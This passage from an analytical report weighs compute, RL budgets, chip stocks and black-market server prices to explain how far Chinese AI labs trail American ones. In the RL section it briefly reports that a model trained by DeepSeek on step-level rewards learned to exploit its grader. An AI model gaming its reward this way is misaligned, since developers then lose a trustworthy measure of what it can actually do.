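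Other evidence suggests that V3's numbers are ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3's design and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. According to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the Swiss open model Apertus has 70 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens using about 6 million Nvidia H200 chip-hours. Those figures imply a utilisation of 29%, a little below V3's.

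DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but that doesn't prove they are true. Anyone can check the parameter count because the model is public, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used. To hide compute, though, a developer would have to falsify both the token count and the chip-hours, and Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting. If anything, it thought the run had taken more chip time than a model of that design should need.

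### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The best-known figure for V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to DeepSeek's report, this excludes earlier research and all the test runs on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries.

The sum is also little help in estimating how many chips a company needs before it can start such a run. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two also used them for trading, research and running finished models. V3's final run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks.

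The same confusion arose over R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. DeepSeek said training R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to Jacobs in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. That sum covers the reinforcement learning DeepSeek added to the finished V3, not the training of V3 itself. Neither model's figure is comparable to an American lab's annual budget, because each covers one training run and the budget covers the whole company.

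### What the 2026 models disclose

DeepSeek remains fairly open, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives active parameters and token counts for two models. These imply that the larger, V4-Pro, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. At V3's training speed per chip, that would take about 7.9 million H800-hours, or more than five months on V3's cluster. DeepSeek probably had more chips by then, or better ones. The smaller model, V4-Flash, took about a quarter less compute than V3, but its base model beat that of V3.2, V3's successor, on most of DeepSeek's tests.

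These totals cover only pre-training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, partly by reinforcement learning, and merged them into one, so the true totals are higher.

According to the blog post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. Training it therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. K3 would have needed about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, and about 1.0 × 10^25 if it was trained on half as many. Its training run was very likely larger than V4-Pro's, but how much larger depends on the token count.

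Compute is harder to estimate for Alibaba's Qwen models. To get a figure for Qwen3.5, *Limite 1B* (2026) had to assume that it used the 36 trillion tokens reported for its predecessor, Qwen3, and it warns that Alibaba's claims about the model family imply larger budgets. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the next-best open-weight model after Kimi K3 in the summer, scoring 51.1 on the Artificial Analysis index against K3's 57.1, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Comparing the models' efficiency would also require their active parameters and training token counts. Developers sometimes publish only part of what a compute estimate needs. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800s but no training time.

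American companies disclose even less about their best models. OpenAI did publish chip-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model with about 5 billion active parameters, but it was never OpenAI's best model. Training it took 2.1 million hours on H100s, which calculate as fast as H800s. If utilisation was 15% to 35%, that is between 1.1 and 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than V3 used.

The usual compute comparison between Chinese models and the closed frontier is nearly two years old. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model it resembled, took 4 × 10^25. The R1 estimate is solid because it is roughly the compute used for V3 plus the compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls the o1 estimate a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards.

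| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 33 (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| gpt-oss (US) | 5 | – | 1.1–2.6 × 10^24, from chip-hours |
| o1 (US) | – | – | 4 × 10^25, speculative |

If the guess for o1 is right, DeepSeek's largest documented run of 2026 used only a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for a model by the end of 2024. That ratio is low enough to count against the talent and diffusion explanations, but it depends on one uncertain number. The largest runs also do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

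### Counting chips instead of training runs

Since the American labs say little about individual runs, analysts also estimate how many chips each developer has. In December 2026, Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the top five American developers averaged 1.37 million B300-equivalents and the top five Chinese developers averaged 130,000. A B300-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia B300. The ratio is about 10, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

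The ratio falls to 6.2 if one instead measures memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate answers, while pre-training depends more on arithmetic speed. The lower ratio makes sense because the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory. Chinese developers are therefore probably at less of a disadvantage in running models than in pre-training them.

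These numbers are estimates that convert each developer's mix of chips into a common unit, and the evidence for the mix is mostly indirect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes how such estimates are made for five American developers from the power capacity they disclose, financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. For Chinese developers, an analyst must also allow for smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which their users have good reason to hide. This uncertainty justifies the wide interval of 6 to 18. An average also reveals little about any single company, since ByteDance probably has many more chips than DeepSeek.

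IFP favours tighter export controls, which is a reason to read its figures carefully. In an earlier analysis, it opposed the sale of Nvidia's B30A to China and estimated that, with a complete export ban and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. It is hard to say which way a bias would run, because supporters of controls can cite a large gap as proof that the controls work or a small one as proof that they leak.

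Other estimates are close. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Wang, in Freedom Frequency, estimates about seven times as much. Both figures are for whole countries, so they need not match a comparison of ten companies, and they may draw on some of the same chip sales data. Still, the ratio is probably between six and ten.

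A B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H800, so a stock of 130,000 B300s could pre-train V4-Pro in about a day. No developer would use its chips that way, since they are in different places and in use for other work. But pre-training clearly takes only a small part of a leading lab's compute, so comparing only final training runs can miss most of a compute shortage.

DeepSeek's training compute roughly doubled each year between V3 and V4-Pro. According to Moonshot's data, as described in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which is a year older. Together these make effective compute grow fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of compute should cause a lag of about 17 months. A sixfold shortage should cause a lag of 13 months, and an 18-fold shortage a lag of 22 months.

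This calculation is crude because it combines figures from two companies, one of which is reporting its own progress, and assumes that the gap in chips carries over to the models. But even the lowest of these estimates is longer than the measured lag of four to nine months. Either Chinese developers put a larger share of their chips into their best models, or something else is making up for part of the shortage.

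### Comparing models of equal compute

One test is to compare a Chinese and an American model that were released at about the same time and trained with the same amount of compute. If they are equally good, Chinese developers use compute as well as American developers do, and the lag must come from having less of it because they lack chips or money. If the Chinese model is worse, the likelier causes are talent and diffusion. If it is better, the Chinese developer has either better methods or help from distillation.

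Release dates matter because methods improve quickly. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored much worse, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to V3's newer methods. Llama 3 was eight months older, so the difference isn't clear evidence of a Chinese advantage. At Moonshot's rate of 2.5 times a year, eight months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8. V3 improved on Llama 3 by more than that, but perhaps not by much.

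Meta was also not the leader. Epoch AI judged V3 to be about six months behind the frontier labs' models in efficiency, a shortfall that would favour talent or diffusion as the explanation. So V3 looks efficient or inefficient depending on which American company's models it is compared with.

The figures for R1 and o1 point the other way again. o1 beat R1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted both scores, so the two were nearly level, but R1 had apparently needed a tenth of the compute. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek being six months behind. GPT-4o came out about seven months before V3, so a developer six months behind should have been about as efficient as OpenAI was when it built GPT-4o, and should have needed similar compute. Either the guess for o1's compute is much too high, or the benchmarks overstated R1's ability, or DeepSeek was further ahead in methods than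 Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI warns that labs tend to publish the scores that suit them.

Even a reliable finding that a Chinese model is efficient would be ambiguous. A distilled model gets some of its ability from compute that someone else used to train the teacher model, and 6ND counts only the compute used to train the student. The effect could be large. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3's developers had also made other improvements. A two- or threefold efficiency advantage would fit distillation or better engineering equally well.

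The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report is not by itself evidence that the developer copied an American model. DeepSeek distilled V3 partly from its own R1 models and used the same technique to merge V4's specialist models.

Better engineering may show that Chinese researchers are as good as any, which would count against the talent explanation. It may also be a response to the shortage. To comply with American rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between H800 chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek's engineers then designed V3 to send each token to experts on at most four machines, which reduced traffic between machines.

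A Chinese shortfall would also be hard to interpret, because a lab with too few chips for experiments may develop worse methods. The shortfall would be weak evidence for the talent explanation unless the two labs also had similar budgets for experiments.

Parity would not distinguish the compute explanation from the capital explanation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* provides slight evidence for compute. It reports that DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". A developer short of money would have given a different reason. However, the paper doesn't name the rules, and its account is somewhat at odds with SemiAnalysis' estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and as many H100s.

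The test cannot currently be applied to the best closed models. If the estimate of an American model's compute could be off by a factor of three in either direction, an apparent threefold Chinese advantage might not exist. That error could be as large as the effect of distillation, which may give no more than a threefold advantage. A usable comparison would require an estimate of the American model's compute that is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

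Comparing open models would be more practical. OpenAI and Nvidia have published enough about some of theirs to compare them with Chinese models of similar size and date. An analyst would have to count compute from the same training stages for each model, which published figures often don't do, as *Limite 1B* cautions about its own chart. The analyst would also need held-out tests, whose questions no developer could have trained for. The result would show whether Chinese labs use compute as efficiently as the American labs that publish their models. It would be weaker evidence about frontier labs, because their best methods may never appear in an open release.

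## Reinforcement learning and the speed at which methods are copied

Most estimates of training compute leave out reinforcement learning (RL), the stage that turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had trained them, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model about four months later. If Chinese developers lag mainly because methods take time to spread, how long they take to copy a method should depend on how well American labs keep it secret. If they lag mainly because they are short of chips, they should quickly copy methods that need little compute but fall further behind as RL runs grow.

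### How RL uses compute

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone before it built R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on both models, each training step used 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, because the model works through a problem in writing before it gives a result. A program then checked every answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases.

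The training algorithm compared the reward for each answer with the rewards for the other 15 answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

It then adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

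If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts with probability 0.99^16, or 85%, so hard problems need far more attempts to teach the model anything. Tasks that take long to check also slow down training. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for this reason, and R1 solved 49% of the problems on a standard software engineering test, not much better than V3's 42%.

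Writing answers occupies most of the chips in RL. Runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used 80 chips, 64 to write answers and 16 to update the model. Updating takes about three times as many operations per token as writing, so each writing chip did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as each updating chip. This is probably because memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write. If so, Chinese labs should be at slightly less of a disadvantage in RL than in pre-training, because IFP estimates that they are less far behind in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

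### Why copied answers are a poor substitute

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of good answers. Anyone can have written them, so a developer can save compute by collecting them from someone else's model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the difference between its own successes and failures. Another model makes different mistakes, so learning to correct those is of limited use. The attempts also need to be recent, since the model changes as it learns. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write fresh answers after every 16 updates.

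Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a lab that distils still needs most of the compute for RL, because most of it goes to generating answers and those answers cannot come from another model. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that developers use distilled data mostly to give a model a start and that the large gains come from RL on the model's own attempts.

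One of DeepSeek's experiments seems to contradict this. The company took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained one version by RL for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned another version, without RL, on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The RL version scored 47.0% on AIME and the fine-tuned version scored 72.6%. The fine-tuned version also did better on the other three benchmarks DeepSeek reported for the pair. For a small model with a much stronger teacher, copying worked better than RL and was cheaper.

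But the copy scored below R1 on all four benchmarks, and R1 had needed RL. The experiment fits Lambert's argument if distillation can bring a model close to its teacher but going further usually requires RL. Lambert recalls an exception, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he gives much of the credit to distillation from Opus.

A copier can also use another lab's model to check answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would make Claude the source of the rewards. This could be valuable where no program can check the result. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and R1-Zero alone generated 35 times as many answers. Lambert thinks these exchanges are extremely unlikely to have fed a live RL run, because they came through so many scattered accounts.

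### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI gives R1 an ECI score of 139.7, three points above o1-mini but three below the full o1, released in December. On AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. DeepSeek had therefore passed OpenAI's first reasoning models, but not the full o1.

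DeepSeek knew from the release of o1 that large-scale RL could greatly improve reasoning, but OpenAI gave no details of the training, as Khatri and colleagues note. OpenAI also hid the models' written reasoning from users. However, DeepSeek already had its RL algorithm, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before the release of o1-preview.

DeepSeek still had to find out which rewards and which models would work. It tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and harder to grade, and the model learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but text has far too many possible continuations. Rewarding only the final result worked better. RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME when applied to two small models, the larger with 16 billion parameters, but it succeeded on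 models with 32 billion or more.

Part of the answer may have come from OpenAI's models. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its restrictions to obtain the hidden reasoning. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI outputs in the pre-training of V3, the base model for R1, but that some web pages it collected contained them. Outsiders cannot settle this without the training data.

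DeepSeek tested whether RL needs reasoning examples from another model by applying it to an Alibaba mathematics model released in August 2024, before anyone could have collected reasoning from o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. Other labs can repeat the experiment because the starting model is public. The result is good evidence that RL can produce reasoning without examples from another model, but it doesn't show that R1 was trained without them.

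The RL itself was cheap. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 breaks down as follows:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek had used for V3, but it is a large increase on earlier practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's fine-tuning and RL. These figures exclude failed attempts and preparatory experiments on smaller models.

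The two main runs took about 12 days on 512 chips, less than a tenth of the 130 days. DeepSeek presumably spent most of the rest working out the method, running experiments and preparing the release. The diffusion explanation roughly predicts this. So does the compute explanation, because a lab with few chips should be able to copy a method that needs so few easily. The episode counts mainly against the strongest form of the talent explanation, in which only researchers in American labs know how to build such a model.

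### Larger runs, fewer figures

Later models used much more RL compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1, and Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert its ratio into chip-hours without knowing o1's RL compute budget.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how large a run would have to be before a chip shortage mattered. A run ten times as large as R1-Zero's would take about a million H800-hours, or three weeks on the 2,048 chips that trained V3, which DeepSeek could have managed. A run a hundred times as large would take ten million hours, over three times V3's entire training. That is six weeks on 10,000 H800s, the number SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek could use. With several experimental runs for each final one, a shortage of chips would cause serious delays.

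Interconnects summarises the RL stages that Chinese developers have described for some 2026 models. Zhipu trained GLM-5 by RL first on reasoning, then on agent tasks (in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal) and then on general tasks. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 by RL across coding, images, reasoning and agent tasks. An American model, MAI-Thinking-1, went through three specialist RL runs, whose results its developers combined by fine-tuning before a last round of RL. The recipes have much in common, so it is hard to believe that Chinese labs still don't know the basic method. But the descriptions don't show how much compute each stage used. GLM-5's three stages could have used ten times as much compute as R1's, or a hundred times.

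### What a tenfold difference costs

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on measuring how results improve with RL compute. For a given model and set of problems, they found that the share of the possible improvement achieved after C chip-hours is

1 / (1 + (M / C)^B),

where M is the compute needed for half of the improvement and B is the steepness of the curve. The possible improvement runs from the model's score before RL up to a ceiling. In their largest run, which used 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, M was about 10,900, B was 1.70 and the ceiling was a score of 64.5% on mathematics problems kept out of the training. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely.

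With these values, 100,000 hours achieve 98% of the possible improvement from RL and 10,000 hours achieve 46%, so a tenfold shortage would deprive the poorer lab of more than half of that improvement. But if the richer lab used a million hours and the poorer one 100,000, the difference would be only about 2%, because both would be near the ceiling. The effect of a tenfold shortage therefore depends on where the two labs are on the curve.

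There may not be a ceiling in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to RL runs on an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. One levels off, and the other adds the same number of points each time compute grows tenfold. Both fitted the observed results well. If the second is right, having a tenth of the compute loses as many points in large runs as in small ones. Even if gains do level off, leading labs can raise the ceiling by moving to a larger model or adding new kinds of task. Neither study measures the effect using a broad capability scale like the ECI, so their results cannot be converted into months of lag.

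A shortage of compute can also make a lab's methods look worse than they are. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, its performance ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but it needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to that ceiling. At 5,000 hours, the model achieves 79% of its possible improvement with the shorter limit and 18% with the longer one. A lab that can spare only 5,000 hours should choose the shorter limit, even if its researchers know that the longer one eventually gives better results.

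Some knowledge matters regardless of compute. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling on performance from 52% to 61%, a gain that extra chips would not have provided. The Chinese lab MiniMax had found that imprecise arithmetic there was a problem and published the fix. Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, adopted it along with a training formula from the same lab. In RL, at least, methods have also spread from China to America. Lambert judges from Chinese labs' open research that they have excellent systems for running RL.

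### Secrecy or scale?

Epoch AI's scores can show whether the delay grew as RL did. The table lists the American reasoning models that set an ECI record and that a Chinese model had matched or passed by mid-August 2026.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7.2 |
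| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The time taken to match OpenAI's models rose from 4.3 months for o1-mini to 9.4 for o3, as the compute explanation predicts. OpenAI had increased its RL compute more than tenfold, while DeepSeek had published a working recipe three months before o3 appeared. If secrecy about that recipe had been the main cause of delay, later models should have been quicker to match. Supporters of the diffusion explanation can reply that o3 and its successors contained new secrets, which may be true, but the claim needs evidence of what those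 secrets were.

However, the comparison is sensitive to what counts as a match and which US model is used. If scores within one point count as equal, Kimi K2 Thinking matched o3 in November 2025, after less than seven months. A Chinese model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks before o3, in less than four months. Ability improves in jumps, so much of the variation in these lags comes from release dates.

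The delay also did not keep growing. It was between five and eight months for every model after o3, which is some evidence against the compute explanation if American RL budgets continued to rise faster than Chinese ones. The most recent delays could still turn out longer, because no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro by mid-August, more than five months after its release. A steady delay would also be unsurprising if Chinese labs increased their RL compute at the same rate as American labs, or if distillation made up for a growing compute shortage.

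The distillation explanation predicts good results from little RL, so testing it requires knowing the RL budgets of recent models. The fullest public account of such a budget at a leading lab is probably still the one for R1. For American models, the public knows how much the budgets grew from o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but not their size.

Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.3 Codex after about five months. Knowing how much RL compute Moonshot and OpenAI each used would help a great deal in explaining that delay. If Moonshot used roughly as much as OpenAI, a shortage of chips for RL did not cause the delay, and the time needed to work out new methods becomes a likelier cause. If Moonshot used a tenth as much, the shortage could explain the delay, but we would then need to explain why the delay was so short, and copied outputs would be one of the first things to look for.

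## Usage limits, waiting times and the price of chips in China

Outsiders can't see how much compute Moonshot or OpenAI uses for training, but customers notice when a service is slow, sold out or more expensive than last month. In 2026 Zhipu and DeepSeek both said publicly that they were short of capacity. A shortage fits both the compute and the capital explanations, but the price of chips in China may help distinguish them.

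### How a shortage reaches customers

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia B300s has 2.3 terabytes of memory, so it can hold one copy and still have some room for the intermediate results that the chips need to store for every conversation in progress.

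Serving many customers at once is much cheaper than serving them one by one, because the chips read parameters from memory for each new token and can use each reading for many requests. But each answer then takes longer, and once the memory is full, new requests have to wait. A company with too few chips can accept slow answers and queues, limit how much each customer uses (a rate limit), stop selling subscriptions, or raise its prices. It can also offer discounts at quiet hours, when some chips would otherwise be idle, or postpone a new model.

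### Zhipu and DeepSeek run short

Zhipu sells programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan. In January 2026 it said it would limit new sign-ups to 20% of their existing level because current users were getting poor performance, according to 1001rss' *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*. The cap began on 23 January. Longport reported that Zhipu released a new quota at 10 a.m. each day, let existing subscribers renew as usual and gave no end date.

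On 12 February, Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers, according to Li and Cash's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). It released its GLM-5 model the same day, and traffic surged within hours. Zhipu had already expanded its clusters of domestic chips several times, but it still reported queues, delays and stuttering output. It asked outside companies to supply computing power, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

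Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January. The capital explanation predicts that limits ease after a lab raises money, but Zhipu's were still tight a month later. This is only slight evidence for the compute explanation, because a company needs more than a few weeks to buy and install chips even in an open market. Liu and Osawa report in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that Zhipu has also considered designing its own chip. That takes years and a lot of money, so the company presumably expected the shortage to last and thought it could pay.

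When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, it said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were available in large quantities, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*.

The sizes of the two models don't explain a twelvefold difference in price. Judging by its active parameters, V4-Pro needs only about 3.8 times as much arithmetic per token. The remaining factor of three looks like a surcharge for scarcity. But DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75% after only days and made the cut permanent in May, even though EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* had reported that the shortage of domestic computing power would ease only in the second half of the year.

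| Date in 2026 | V4-Pro price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| April, at launch | 24 yuan |
| Late April, made permanent in May | 6 yuan |
| From 17 August, at peak hours | 27 yuan |

If DeepSeek had run out of chips, it had no obvious reason to cut its price by three quarters. It may have found more chips, overestimated demand, or cared more about winning customers than about serving them quickly. By July it was planning to double its rates at peak hours, according to Digitimes' *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). The August increase was much larger and took the peak price above the original one. A self-published post by 科技前线站, *AI大模型DeepSeek为何突然涨价350%* (2026; roughly, "Why has DeepSeek suddenly raised prices by 350%?"), attributed the increase partly to computing costs and partly to a new interest in making money. Both explanations are plausible, so it is hard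 to measure scarcity from a lab's own prices.

Delays are also hard to interpret. Digitimes expected the official version of V4 in mid-July, but DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro on 13 August, while it was expanding its computing capacity and raising funds, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Either a chip shortage or a bug could have caused the delay.

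### American labs ration too

The leading American developers have about ten times as many chips as the leading Chinese ones, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and imposed rate limits by April. A usage limit is evidence that demand exceeds supply at the current price, which can happen to a leader as easily as to a follower.

This weakens the earlier invented example, in which a usage cap had a probability of 0.8 under the compute explanation and 0.3 under the talent explanation. If labs with plenty of chips also often ration their customers, the 0.3 is too low. Raising it to 0.6 halves the ratio to about 1.3, so the cap hardly counts against the talent explanation.

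Chinese labs' low prices also contribute to their queues. At launch, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's model and $30 for OpenAI's. A company charging about a seventh of its rivals' price can run out of capacity without being unusually short of chips. If DeepSeek charged American prices, it might lose many of its customers and no longer have queues.

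We also don't know how serving limits affect training. A lab may turn customers away to keep its chips for research, leaving its next model unaffected. Or it may maintain its service by taking chips from research, which would delay the next model. The lab with the longest queue could therefore be the one that gives up the least training. Zhipu's engineers found extra capacity within hours of GLM-5's release, and some of it may have come from research.

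### Running the same model elsewhere

Open-weight models allow a better comparison, because companies outside China can download V4-Pro or Kimi K3, run it on chips that Chinese labs cannot legally buy, and sell access. Since the parameters are the same, differences in speed and price come from the chips, the software, the number of customers and the seller's margin.

Anyone could collect the data by sending the same request to each host every hour for a few weeks and recording how long the answer takes to start, how many tokens then arrive per second and how often the host rejects the request. Distance from the host's servers delays the start by a fraction of a second but hardly affects the speed after that.

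If DeepSeek's own service is as fast as an American host's at night but much slower in the afternoon, its chips and software are good enough, but it has too few chips for its busiest hours. If it is slow even at night, the cause is more likely to be weaker chips or poor engineering, and poor engineering would be some evidence for the talent explanation.

Foreign hosts' prices are also useful evidence, because these hosts have no training costs to recover and compete with others selling the same model. Their prices should be fairly close to the cost of serving the model on chips bought at world prices. DeepSeek's peak price of 27 yuan is about $4. If several American hosts could profitably sell the same tokens for $2 (an invented figure), expensive chips would be one possible reason for the difference, but DeepSeek might also want a larger margin.

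The hosts would have to run the same version of the model, since some compress the parameters to save memory. The measurements would also have to come from the same day, because serving software improves quickly after a release. SemiAnalysis tracked V4-Pro's performance over its first 43 days for this reason. Even a careful comparison wouldn't distinguish the compute explanation from the capital explanation.

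### What a B300 costs in China

The price of the chips themselves is more useful for that. The premium is

premium = (price in China / price abroad) − 1.

If Chinese buyers have money but cannot get chips, they should bid prices well above those abroad, and supply should rise little in response. If they lack money, chips should be cheap or sit unused. The talent, diffusion and distillation explanations predict little about chip prices or idle chips, because a lab can pay high prices for chips and still lag for another reason.

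A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China in April 2026 and about $550,000 in the United States, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The Chinese price was therefore about 82% higher. Late in 2025, the same server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States, a difference of about 14%.

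Part of any premium is unrelated to scarcity, because smugglers charge for their risk. Nvidia also provides no service or support for smuggled servers. But buyers faced most of these drawbacks in 2025 too, so the rise in the premium from 14% to 82% is better evidence of scarcity than the 82% itself. The Standard's sources attributed the rise to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, including the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips. The crackdown probably also increased the amount smugglers charge for their risk.

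| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | – | 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 82% |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan | $400,000 | 175% |
| November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | – | 400–500% |

The figures for July 2025 come from Digitimes, and those for June 2026 from TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. TechSpot's American price looks low, and the June premium would be 100% if calculated with the April price of $550,000 instead. The November figure is the top of a range of quotes in Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and a seller can quote any price. The direction over 2026 is still clear.

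Chips also became scarcer outside China, so the premium is more informative than the Chinese price alone. Spot rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 28% between May and November, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* ("Nvidia B200 spot rents in November up 28% on six months earlier"). Rents for older chips such as the A100 rose much less. But in China, the price of a server with five-year-old A100s had roughly tripled by June, to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Buyers who pay that much for obsolete chips have some money and few alternatives.

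The same report also blames China's customs service, which had frozen imports of chips that were legal to buy. The compute explanation covers shortages from any cause, but the United States could not have ended this one just by relaxing its own rules.

### Rents tell a less simple story

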